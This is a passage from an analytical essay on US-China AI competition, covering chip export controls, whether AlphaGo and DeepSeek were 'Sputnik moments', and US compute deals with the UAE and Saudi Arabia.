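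The shortage first showed when laboratories ran their models for users. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it had to acknowledge complaints that the model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing K3. RAND argues that one should look for the controls' effect in this capacity to run models, because if AI systems do the work of employees, a country with ten times the computing power can run far more of them, even if its best model is only slightly better.

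Complaints of shortage don't prove that the controls caused it. Amazon also says it won't have enough computing power for its customers in 2026 or 2027, and nobody stops it from buying chips. Chinese executives may also blame American rules for delays that have other causes. The effect of the controls is clearer in the case of ByteDance and Alibaba, which applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The two companies evidently thought they could pay for the chips, but they lacked permission, because BIS, the office that runs the controls, returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much computing power as China was renting in total.

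Critics reply that the controls pushed China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. Zhang Yi, the founder of the research firm iiMedia, told The Straits Times that the move to Chinese hardware and software would become "irreversible". Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips, which would be the critics' strongest evidence so far if it works.

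Market shares are weaker evidence, because they also rise when foreign chips leave the market. The research firm TrendForce expects the Chinese chips' share to rise from 45% in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2026, while their shipments grow by about 83%. Those figures imply a smaller market overall. If the whole market was 100 in 2025, Chinese sales would rise from 45 to about 82, which is 90% of a market of about 91.

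It is also unclear how much of the switch to Chinese chips the American controls caused. Beijing had subsidised chipmaking for years before 2022, and in 2026 it kept out an Nvidia chip that Washington was willing to sell. The controls plausibly pushed Chinese laboratories to develop more efficient methods, but American companies, which have many more chips, can use the methods that those laboratories publish.

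The controls probably slowed China, first in serving users and running experiments and only later in training its best models. China remained months behind the United States, which is consistent with this because nobody knows how small the gap would have been if Chinese companies could have bought whatever they wanted.

### Forecasts for 2027

Despite their disagreements, both sides expect 2027 to be difficult for Chinese laboratories after the November 2026 rule on renting.

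For those who think the controls work, their effect depends heavily on enforcement. Rhodium Group estimates that strict action against renting, smuggling and H200 sales would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times to twelve. ChinaTalk's model implies that each 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's supply of computing power for frontier work by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The effect on the models themselves could be smaller.

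At 3.25 months per doubling, a change from six times to twelve would add only about three months to China's lag. Individual companies could suffer much more. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but one person familiar with the matter told Reuters the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's work said Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if the company lost all foreign computing power.

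The rule is unlikely to reduce China's total. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 2.8 million of them rented. If the rule stopped every rental and nothing else changed, China would still have 6 million, about 30% more than in the autumn of 2026.

Those who stress substitution expect Chinese chips to fill part of the gap in 2027 and most of it later. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. The bank UBS thinks domestic firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, while TrendForce thinks they could do so in 2026. The boldest forecast came in June 2026, before the rule, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027.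 Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long".

The main disagreement is about 2030. Rhodium estimates that, under strict enforcement, the American advantage that year would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five times if it grows fast. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, takes the slow-growth case seriously. It argues that strict sanctions, extended to key equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if AI advances more slowly than the group expects.

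### Kokotajlo's claim, for the world and for China

Kokotajlo claimed that the chip battle wasn't slowing overall hardware progress much, and for the world as a whole he was right. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, scores about 15,800 on total processing performance, the US government's measure, and Rubin scores about 140,000, a ninefold increase in roughly four years. American customers took most of the chips that China couldn't buy.

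For China, the answer depends on whether one means the chips it uses or the chips it can make. Its stock of computing power has grown fast. In a report covered in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, the market researcher IDC and the Chinese server-maker Inspur forecast growth of 88% in 2026, to about 2,600 exaflops. If the report counts 16-bit operations, that is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. This is less than the institute's total, but it may leave out chips abroad.

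China's own Ascend 950DT scores about 8,000 on the same measure, half as much as the H100, and SMIC is still at a generation that leading factories reached in 2018. Chinese hardware might have trailed even without controls, but the refusal to sell SMIC better machines is a large part of why it hasn't caught up. If Kokotajlo's sentence meant that the battle would hardly hold back Chinese chipmaking, it was badly wrong.

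## Two "Sputnik moments": AlphaGo and DeepSeek

Commentators have said that both China and the United States have had a "Sputnik moment" in AI. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the best human players of Go, a board game played in China for more than 2,500 years. Many writers say this shocked the Chinese government into trying to lead the world in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked the United States by releasing a cheap model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public one. Neither event had everything that made the original Sputnik so important.

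### What happened in 1957 and 1958

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. Sputnik 1 was no bigger than a beach ball (CNAS, 2017) and did little except send a radio signal. Americans looked for it in the night sky and tuned in to its signal. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, Malik (2025) quotes the concern in a confidential White House report that American prestige had "sustained a severe blow". When the United States tried to launch its own satellite that December, the rocket exploded on the launch pad. The first successful American launch came on 31 January 1958.

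The US government created new institutions within a year of Sputnik's launch. In February 1958 it set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, to pay for ambitious military research. In July Congress passed a law creating NASA, which opened in October. The National Defense Education Act, passed in September, provided about a billion dollars for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages.

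These events suggest four elements to look for in any later case:

1. Surprise. Most Americans hadn't expected the launch. Their government had less excuse, since both countries had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites.
2. A capability the other side lacks. For four months only the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit. The rocket worried American officials more, because it could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and they had no working missile with that range.
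3. Public alarm. Ordinary people, newspapers and politicians all thought the country had fallen behind.
4. State mobilisation. The government passes laws, founds agencies or spends money that it otherwise wouldn't have, or not so soon.

The US response to Sputnik built partly on earlier work. NASA took over an aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees, and officials had been working on an education bill before Sputnik's launch. A later "Sputnik moment" therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because some of the plans were older than the shock.

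### How China received AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In 2014, people still expected a program that strong to be another decade away, according to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*. Allison and Schmidt wrote in their Belfer Center essay that most people in China had been confident that no machine could beat a Go champion.

Lee writes in *AI Superpowers* that more than 280 million people in China watched the five games, which most Americans barely noticed. In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the Chinese player who was then the best in the world, in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, and won all three games. The authorities had blocked live video at the last minute, which suggests that they expected a defeat and found the prospect embarrassing.

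It is harder to say how alarmed people were. Lee describes an "artificial-intelligence fever" in which investors, students and company founders rushed into the field, which sounds more like excitement than fear. He also admits that the reaction didn't quite match America's to Sputnik. The Chinese military was interested too, as *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) described a few weeks before the government published its plan.

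China did lack the capability, but not for long. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's design in a scientific journal before the match with Lee Sedol, whereas the Soviet Union had not published the plans of the rocket that launched Sputnik. By early 2017, the Chinese company Tencent had a program, Fine Art, that could beat top professionals.

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth almost $150 billion. It covered farming, medicine, courts, policing and guided missiles. Local governments followed with their own plans, and the city of Tianjin had already proposed a $5 billion fund.

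### Who called it a Sputnik moment

The earliest prominent use of "Sputnik moment" for AlphaGo seems to date from the day the plan came out. In a New York Times report, reprinted in AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), two professors who had advised the Chinese government said Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on politicians there. The reporter then called the event "a sort of Sputnik moment for China" and credited the thought to the professors, but didn't put the phrase in quotation marks, so it could be theirs or the reporter's.

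Other publications picked it up within days. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) credited the Times and headed the item "China declares AI war with U.S." Quartz also relied on the Times and noted that the newspaper had not named the professors. A longer version from CNAS in August called AlphaGo the second Sputnik. Lee made "China's Sputnik moment" a heading in his book the following year, and Allison and Schmidt used the phrase in 2020.

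Later writers state the claim more firmly than the professors did, but they disagree about which match was the Sputnik moment. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, identifies it as the 2016 match, which it says taught China both that AI would decide economic and military superiority and that China was behind. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* identifies it as the 2017 match, which it says "spurred China into a concerted, state-directed effort" to catch up. Lee's account is partly independent because he worked in Beijing and saw the excitement himself, but much of the rest of this literature may go back to two unnamed people in one newspaper article.

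In less than four months, the phrase was being applied to US officials instead of to China's supposed response to American AI. The address of a VentureBeat article published by November 2017, which the Lifeboat Foundation links to, includes the claim that US officials "are having a Sputnik moment" over Chinese AI. The American government did little at first. The White House had just proposed cutting the budgets of several agencies that paid for AI research. President Trump signed an order on AI in February 2019, but it came with no new funding, according to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*.

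### Did AlphaGo cause the plan?

The match against Ke Jie came too late to have been the main cause. He lost his last game on 27 May 2017, and the State Council finished the document six weeks later, on 8 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). That is too little time to draft a Chinese plan of this kind and get the many ministries involved to agree to it. The office that later carried out this one included 16 agencies.

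Some of the work behind the plan began before the match against Lee Sedol, though the match came sixteen months before the plan and could have influenced it. On 21 December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Engineering approved a major study of how China should develop "AI 2.0". Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, led the study. DeepMind revealed AlphaGo five weeks after the approval, and the match took place six weeks after that.

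There is good evidence that this study influenced the plan. In 2016 Pan proposed five directions for AI 2.0: learning from big data, combining the intelligence of crowds over the internet, combining text with images and sound, joining human and machine intelligence, and building autonomous systems. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) lists all five among the "AI 2.0" technologies to be developed under the plan. The government later put Pan in charge of the plan's advisory committee.

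Pan published his five directions after the match, so the approval date shows only that the study had begun, not what it would recommend. AlphaGo could have influenced the list, but it doesn't seem to have influenced it much. Pan based his argument mainly on the spread of phones, sensors and data and on the needs of Chinese cities and factories, and AlphaGo was one example among many. He also thought machines were unlikely to surpass general human intelligence in the next sixty years, which doesn't fit well with the idea that he was starting a race to build such a machine.

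Other government plans had mentioned AI or robots before the match. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists Made in China 2025, from May 2015, and the Internet Plus plan, from July 2015. A three-year plan specifically for AI came out in May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol lost, and officials had probably started on it before the match. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, which may have given Chinese planners another reason to write a strategy.

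Creemers and colleagues also offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that China's science ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant, linking it to almost every other programme it ran. They call the plan "not a moonshot", because the Moon programme had one clear goal and the Chinese plan was a long wish list with little explanation of how to achieve it. Some phrases were there only to keep other parts of the bureaucracy happy.

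AlphaGo probably did increase funding and attention for AI. The two professors claimed that it helped bring new funds into the field, which is more modest than saying it caused the plan. If they are right, AlphaGo helped much as Sputnik helped the education bill, which officials had already been preparing but which might not have passed in 1958 without a shock. The claim is plausible, but the professors are the only insiders behind it, and no public record shows what the leadership would have spent without the match.

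The state was also less central than the comparison suggests. New America argues that the government was joining a trend that private companies had started. In 2017 it named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek as a "national team" and assigned each a field, such as driverless cars for Baidu, but all four were already working in their assigned fields. Two earlier national efforts, for the "internet of things" and for big data, seemed to have fizzled out.

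### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had made by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. Both models were open-weight. The $5.6 million cost of training V3 caught people's attention.

The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training took about 2.79 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). DeepSeek assumed that a chip rents for $2 an hour, which gives a cost of $5.58 million. The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, so training lasted about 57 days.

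Some people thought the number was fake. Among the reactions that Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reproduces is a post by Neal Khosla, who called DeepSeek "a ccp state psyop" and accused it of faking the low cost to damage American companies. But one can check whether the hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes

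6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which is about ten times as many as GPT-3 needed. Spread over 2.79 million hours, it comes to about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip. An H800 can do nearly 1,000 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, and developers commonly get a third or more of the advertised speed. DeepSeek also did much of the work on 8-bit numbers, which is faster. The hours are therefore quite believable.

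People misunderstood the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek's report says that it covers only the final training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of obtaining data, and the later training that produced R1, which DeepSeek put at $294,000 in September 2025. It assumes rented chips, though DeepSeek had its own. At an illustrative $30,000 each, buying 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times as much.

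DeepSeek also had many more chips than it used for V3. According to Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, it had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021 and had its own supercomputer. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and that its servers had cost well over a billion dollars. If so, V3's final training used about 4% of the Hopper chips. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed these estimates. Goodrich cites other estimates that put the cost of the model nearer $100 million, including engineering and other accumulated costs.

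Comparisons with the cost of American models were often careless. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares V3's $5.6 million training cost with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That estimate, from Stanford's AI Index, was for GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training more than two years before V3. DeepSeek was very efficient, but it wasn't fourteen times as efficient as its American contemporaries. A large part of the difference is due to the passage of time, because developers can reach any given level of ability more cheaply each year.

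### The panic of January 2025

On Sunday 26 January the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in total, by RUSI's count.

According to RUSI, investors sold because they thought AI might need fewer chips than expected and realised that Chinese competitors were stronger than they had assumed. The fear about chip demand now looks mistaken. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* pointed out at the time that people often use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper, as happened with coal in the nineteenth century. By the summer of 2025, Nvidia's shares were back above their level before the fall.

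The second fear was better founded. Goodrich said American companies had thought they were two years ahead, but he put the lead at three to six months. Epoch AI later measured an average lead of about seven months since 2023. DeepSeek therefore corrected a mistaken belief about the gap, which anyone could have corrected earlier by comparing Chinese and American models on the same tests.

The surprise came more from publicity than from technology. When the market fell, the $5.6 million figure had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week. Between R1's release and the fall, DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's download chart and the Western press noticed.

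DeepSeek fit the second element, a capability the other side lacks, least well. OpenAI had shown a reasoning model, o1, the previous September. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, R1 beat o1 on two mathematics tests and one programming test, but there was evidence that it did less well on private tests. Malik cites an audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sources. DeepSeek's chatbot repeated false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time, compared with averages of 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. It repeated false claims less often mainly because it gave no answer more often.

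Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model that anyone could download. By Engelsberg Ideas' figures, the model, R1, was also 27 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. These were commercial advantages, and American companies were free to copy DeepSeek's published methods. DeepSeek also struggled to serve its new users and stopped accepting registrations. It blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thinks a shortage of chips is the more likely cause.

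### Did Washington mobilise?

Several large American efforts appeared around the same time, and people often mention them together with DeepSeek. Most can't have been responses to it.

| Step | Date | Whose money | A response to DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A congressional commission proposes a "Manhattan Project" for AI | November 2024 | Government, if Congress had agreed | No |
| Trump cancels Biden's order on AI safety | 20 January 2025 | None | No |
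| Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project | 21 January 2025 | Private | No |
| Microsoft and Meta keep their spending plans | After the panic | Private | No, the plans were older |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | None | Plausibly |
| The Genesis Mission, on AI for science | November 2025 | Government | Weak evidence |

Stargate is the easiest to mistake for a government response to R1, because Trump announced it at the White House the day after the model came out. But OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had already been planning the project, and they were to fund it with their own and their investors' money, as if an aircraft company in 1958 had paid for its own satellites. Hetzner, writing on the day of the panic, described it as a Trump administration programme.

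The licence requirement for the H20 chip is the best candidate for a real response. Goodrich reported that lawmakers from both parties called for restrictions on the chip after R1's release because it was good for running models like DeepSeek's. The government imposed the requirement less than three months later, but promised in July to grant the licences. The requirement was also a restriction rather than an effort to build something, as were the bans that several states and federal agencies placed on DeepSeek's app on official devices.

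Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry and left the response mostly to industry. The Genesis Mission was closer to the government's 1958 response to Sputnik. Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' data and computers for AI research, in an order that compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. But it came ten months after the panic and depended on money Congress had already approved or would approve later. In the meantime, the administration had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic computing research, by more than half, which suggests it did not see the release as another Sputnik. Congress refused most of the cut.

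The Chinese government did more for its AI industry in those weeks than the US government did. Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, on the day R1 came out. Goodrich reported that around the same time China announced a national AI investment fund and the Bank of China promised up to $134 billion in loans. China mobilised even though its own company had caused the shock, and it had presumably prepared these measures before the panic began.

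### The argument over the comparison

The American columnist Fareed Zakaria makes the most enthusiastic case for the Sputnik comparison in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, where he calls the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". The Soviet Union was good at rockets, but few people thought its economy was more advanced than America's. DeepSeek was a private company that had done well, with little money, in what he considers the most important technology of the future, despite years of American efforts to stop China. This is a good argument that China is a stronger economic rival than the Soviet Union was, but it doesn't show that R1 put China ahead.

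The critics reject the comparison for different reasons. Malik thinks it reflects "American neuroses" more than anything about DeepSeek. He argues that if an American university had built R1, people would have praised it and there would have been no global panic. That seems right, but the same was true of Sputnik, since nobody in Washington would have panicked over a French satellite. Alarm about who has a technology can be reasonable even if the technology is modest. His stronger point is that R1 did nothing new technically and changed only the economics.

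Yasir Atalan of CSIS points out that the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips and drew on American research. He also says that AI is a continuing race, unlike the one-off feat of launching the first satellite. His first point is strong, but the second is weaker because Sputnik also began a long contest, in which the United States overtook the Soviet Union during the following decade.

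Atalan thinks the Chinese government probably coordinated R1's release with those of three other Chinese laboratories that announced strong models at about the same time, but he gives no direct evidence. Companies that wanted to finish before Chinese New Year on 29 January would also have released their models close together. Goodrich thought that R1's release on the day of Trump's inauguration could have been a coincidence, and that Chinese state media then took advantage of it.

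Huw Roberts argued in the RUSI commentary that a real Sputnik moment would require China to surpass American capabilities, and he saw two ways this could happen. Chinese researchers could succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled more closely on the brain. Or Chinese companies could put ordinary AI to much better use, and Americans would slowly realise that they had chosen the wrong path. The second would matter a great deal, but it would not be a Sputnik moment because it lacks surprise. Roberts also judged that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in advanced AI in the medium term if progress kept coming from larger models and more computing power. Nearly two years later that judgment has held, and DeepSeek's V4 was months behind the American frontier when it came out in 2026.

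People who agreed on the facts also drew opposite conclusions about export controls. Atalan wanted more targeted controls because DeepSeek had found ways around the broad ones. Goodrich regretted that the government had taken a year to stop sales of the H800, since an earlier ban might have forced DeepSeek to use older chips. Calling R1 a Sputnik moment makes doing nothing sound irresponsible, but it doesn't help decide between these two views.

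### What the older stories got right

The writers who expected a sudden Chinese success to frighten Americans were right. They were also right that people would call it a "Sputnik moment", but this was easy to predict because American politicians and generals use the phrase often. President Obama said in 2011 that his generation faced its Sputnik moment, referring to research, education and clean energy. In 2021 the country's top general came close to using the phrase for a Chinese missile test. By January 2025 writers had been applying it to AI for more than seven years.

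They were much less accurate about what the shock would look like. In *2034* China reveals a secret military capability by crippling American warships, and the American government learns at once that it is outmatched. DeepSeek was a small company that had grown out of a hedge fund. It gave its model away and explained how it had built it. Nvidia's shareholders suffered most. DeepSeek wasn't on China's national team of AI companies, and Goodrich describes it as an outlier without strong ties to the government.

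The 2017 plan doesn't seem to have had much to do with DeepSeek. Liang first used AI to trade shares, and he bought his chips with his fund's money. This weakens Alice Han's suggestion in Engelsberg Ideas that historians may come to see AlphaGo as the true Sputnik moment because companies like DeepSeek grew out of China's fear of American supremacy in AI. Still, the general enthusiasm after 2016 probably did help, by drawing students and money into the field.

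The phrase "Sputnik moment" also hides how badly Americans misjudged the Soviet Union after 1957. Sputnik helped persuade them that they were far behind in long-range missiles, and they hurried to close a gap that didn't exist.

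## Computing deals with the Gulf states and other middle powers

Kai-Fu Lee thought most countries would lose out in AI whichever superpower won. In *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, Chandler (2018) summarized the outlook in Lee's book as one in which smaller countries would have to align behind the United States or China in rival blocs. Lee's own words were that other nations would "be left to pick up the scraps". Lee expected American companies to win the developed markets and gave Chinese companies a better chance in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

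The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are middle powers, meaning states other than the US and China with enough money, energy, territory or industry to matter in AI. Both have made their largest computing deals with American companies.

Few of the other older works gave third countries much to do. In the precipice model, every team is a racer and none sells the others chips or electricity. Kokotajlo barely mentioned third countries, and players without advanced AI had little to do in *Intelligence Rising*, according to its designers. The congressional commission of 2021 needed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines, but only as partners in an American policy. The clearest exception is the war novel *2034*, in which India uses force against both sides to stop the fighting, though India's influence comes from its armed forces rather than computing.

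### The diffusion rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted the whole world into three groups. Its official name was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Britain | Unlimited |
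| Middle group | Most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Poland | Licences up to a national cap |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others | Presumption of denial |

The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the American rules' measure of computing power). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed about 50,000 of them. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as many.

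Companies could get around the cap in two ways. A company from the middle group could apply for trusted status and then build large data centres at approved sites. A company from the US or a close ally could get a broader approval to build almost anywhere, but it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the US and allied countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the US. The UAE could therefore have hosted a lot of computing power under the rule, most easily if American companies owned it.

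The rule also required licences to export the parameters of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the parameters had been published. A company in India could have freely downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, but an American developer would have needed a licence to send that company the parameters of a closed model above the threshold. American companies could have kept such models on their own servers in India without a licence, subject to conditions.

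On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry, partners and allies had protested. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, in the same document that restricted renting chips abroad.

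The older 2023 licence requirement, which covered the Gulf states, stayed in force, so Washington could bargain with each country separately. The cap had treated Kenya and the UAE alike, whereas bargaining favours countries with a lot to offer.

### G42 and Microsoft

The UAE had begun to side with the United States before the diffusion rule existed. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the country's main AI company, G42. G42 had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, and in January 2024 the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate it. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

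Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, which Varma also mentions in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). The two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to remove its Huawei equipment. This was very close to the forced choice in Chandler's summary, but the UAE chose the United States, which Lee had thought less likely to win the region.

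By November 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, or about 6,800 H100s. In September it had received licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. These were for Microsoft's own data centres and had not shipped by November, according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US15bln in UAE*.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

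On 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the diffusion rule, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a computing campus. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centres. G42 would build it and run it with American companies. Only the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers could use its computing power. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project by G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

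Reuters reported that month on a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If a GB300 uses about 2 kW, including its share of power for servers and cooling, 500,000 would need about 1 GW. At that rate, the 5 GW campus would take five years to fill and hold 2.5 million chips.

The licences were for much less. The first under the agreement went to American customers such as Oracle and covered chips worth several billion dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. G42's chips would need about 70 megawatts (MW), or 1.4% of the planned campus's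 power capacity.

Even so, 35,000 GB300s were more than the diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed the entire country. Nvidia rates the chip at 15 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. The 35,000 chips therefore total 2.1 billion, more than two and a half times the cap. G42 might have obtained as many chips through the rule's route for trusted companies, so this doesn't show that the UAE gained from the rule's withdrawal.

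The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He didn't say how many. In August an executive of Khazna, the company building the data centres, said workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that he expected to hand over capacity to customers that year.

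Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that officials in June expected 500 MW by the end of the year. The 200 MW figure is more credible because it matches the two buildings. On 27 October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that the 200 MW was still expected and that everything beyond the first phase existed only on paper.

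| Buyer or project | Announced or reported plan | Licensed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion, 2023–2029 | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s | 21,500 by November 2025; the rest due within months |
| American companies at the campus | Up to 400,000 chips a year | Several billion dollars' worth | No public figure |
| G42 | Up to 100,000 chips a year | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | First batch by May 2026, size undisclosed |
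| The campus itself | 5 GW | Does not apply | Two 100 MW buildings enclosed by August 2026; not confirmed as running by late October |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | About 600,000 Nvidia chips | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | No public figure |

### Electricity and money for chips

American companies have the chips but often can't get electricity quickly. The National reports that projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the American grid, and that a new AI campus can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together.

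The UAE doesn't have the electricity for the whole campus yet. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used about 3. Running the campus at its full 5 GW all year would take about 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the national total. One project under construction combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply a steady 1 GW from 2027, at a cost of $6.1 billion. Supplying the full campus that way would take five such projects and about $30 billion. A 1 GW gas plant for data centres is cheaper to build, at $980 million, but it needs fuel.

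Cheap power and fast construction are stronger attractions of the campus than its location. The campus's promoters also stress the location because nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, but a signal in optical fibre covers that distance in about 16 milliseconds. Even from the other side of the world, the delay is small compared with the seconds a chatbot takes to write an answer.

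The UAE also offers capital. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, lists Emirati investments in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals. In 2026 he spoke of $1 trillion already invested in the United States and $1.4 trillion to come over ten years. Both figures cover all sectors. The second is hard to take at face value because it comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output, though the country can also draw on very large state funds.

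In return, the UAE gets American models as well as chips. In November 2026 its state oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's systems to plan production and make commercial decisions, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The deals also give Washington a way to shape other countries' policies. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" and predicts that the November licences will set a precedent for later ones.

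### Iranian attacks

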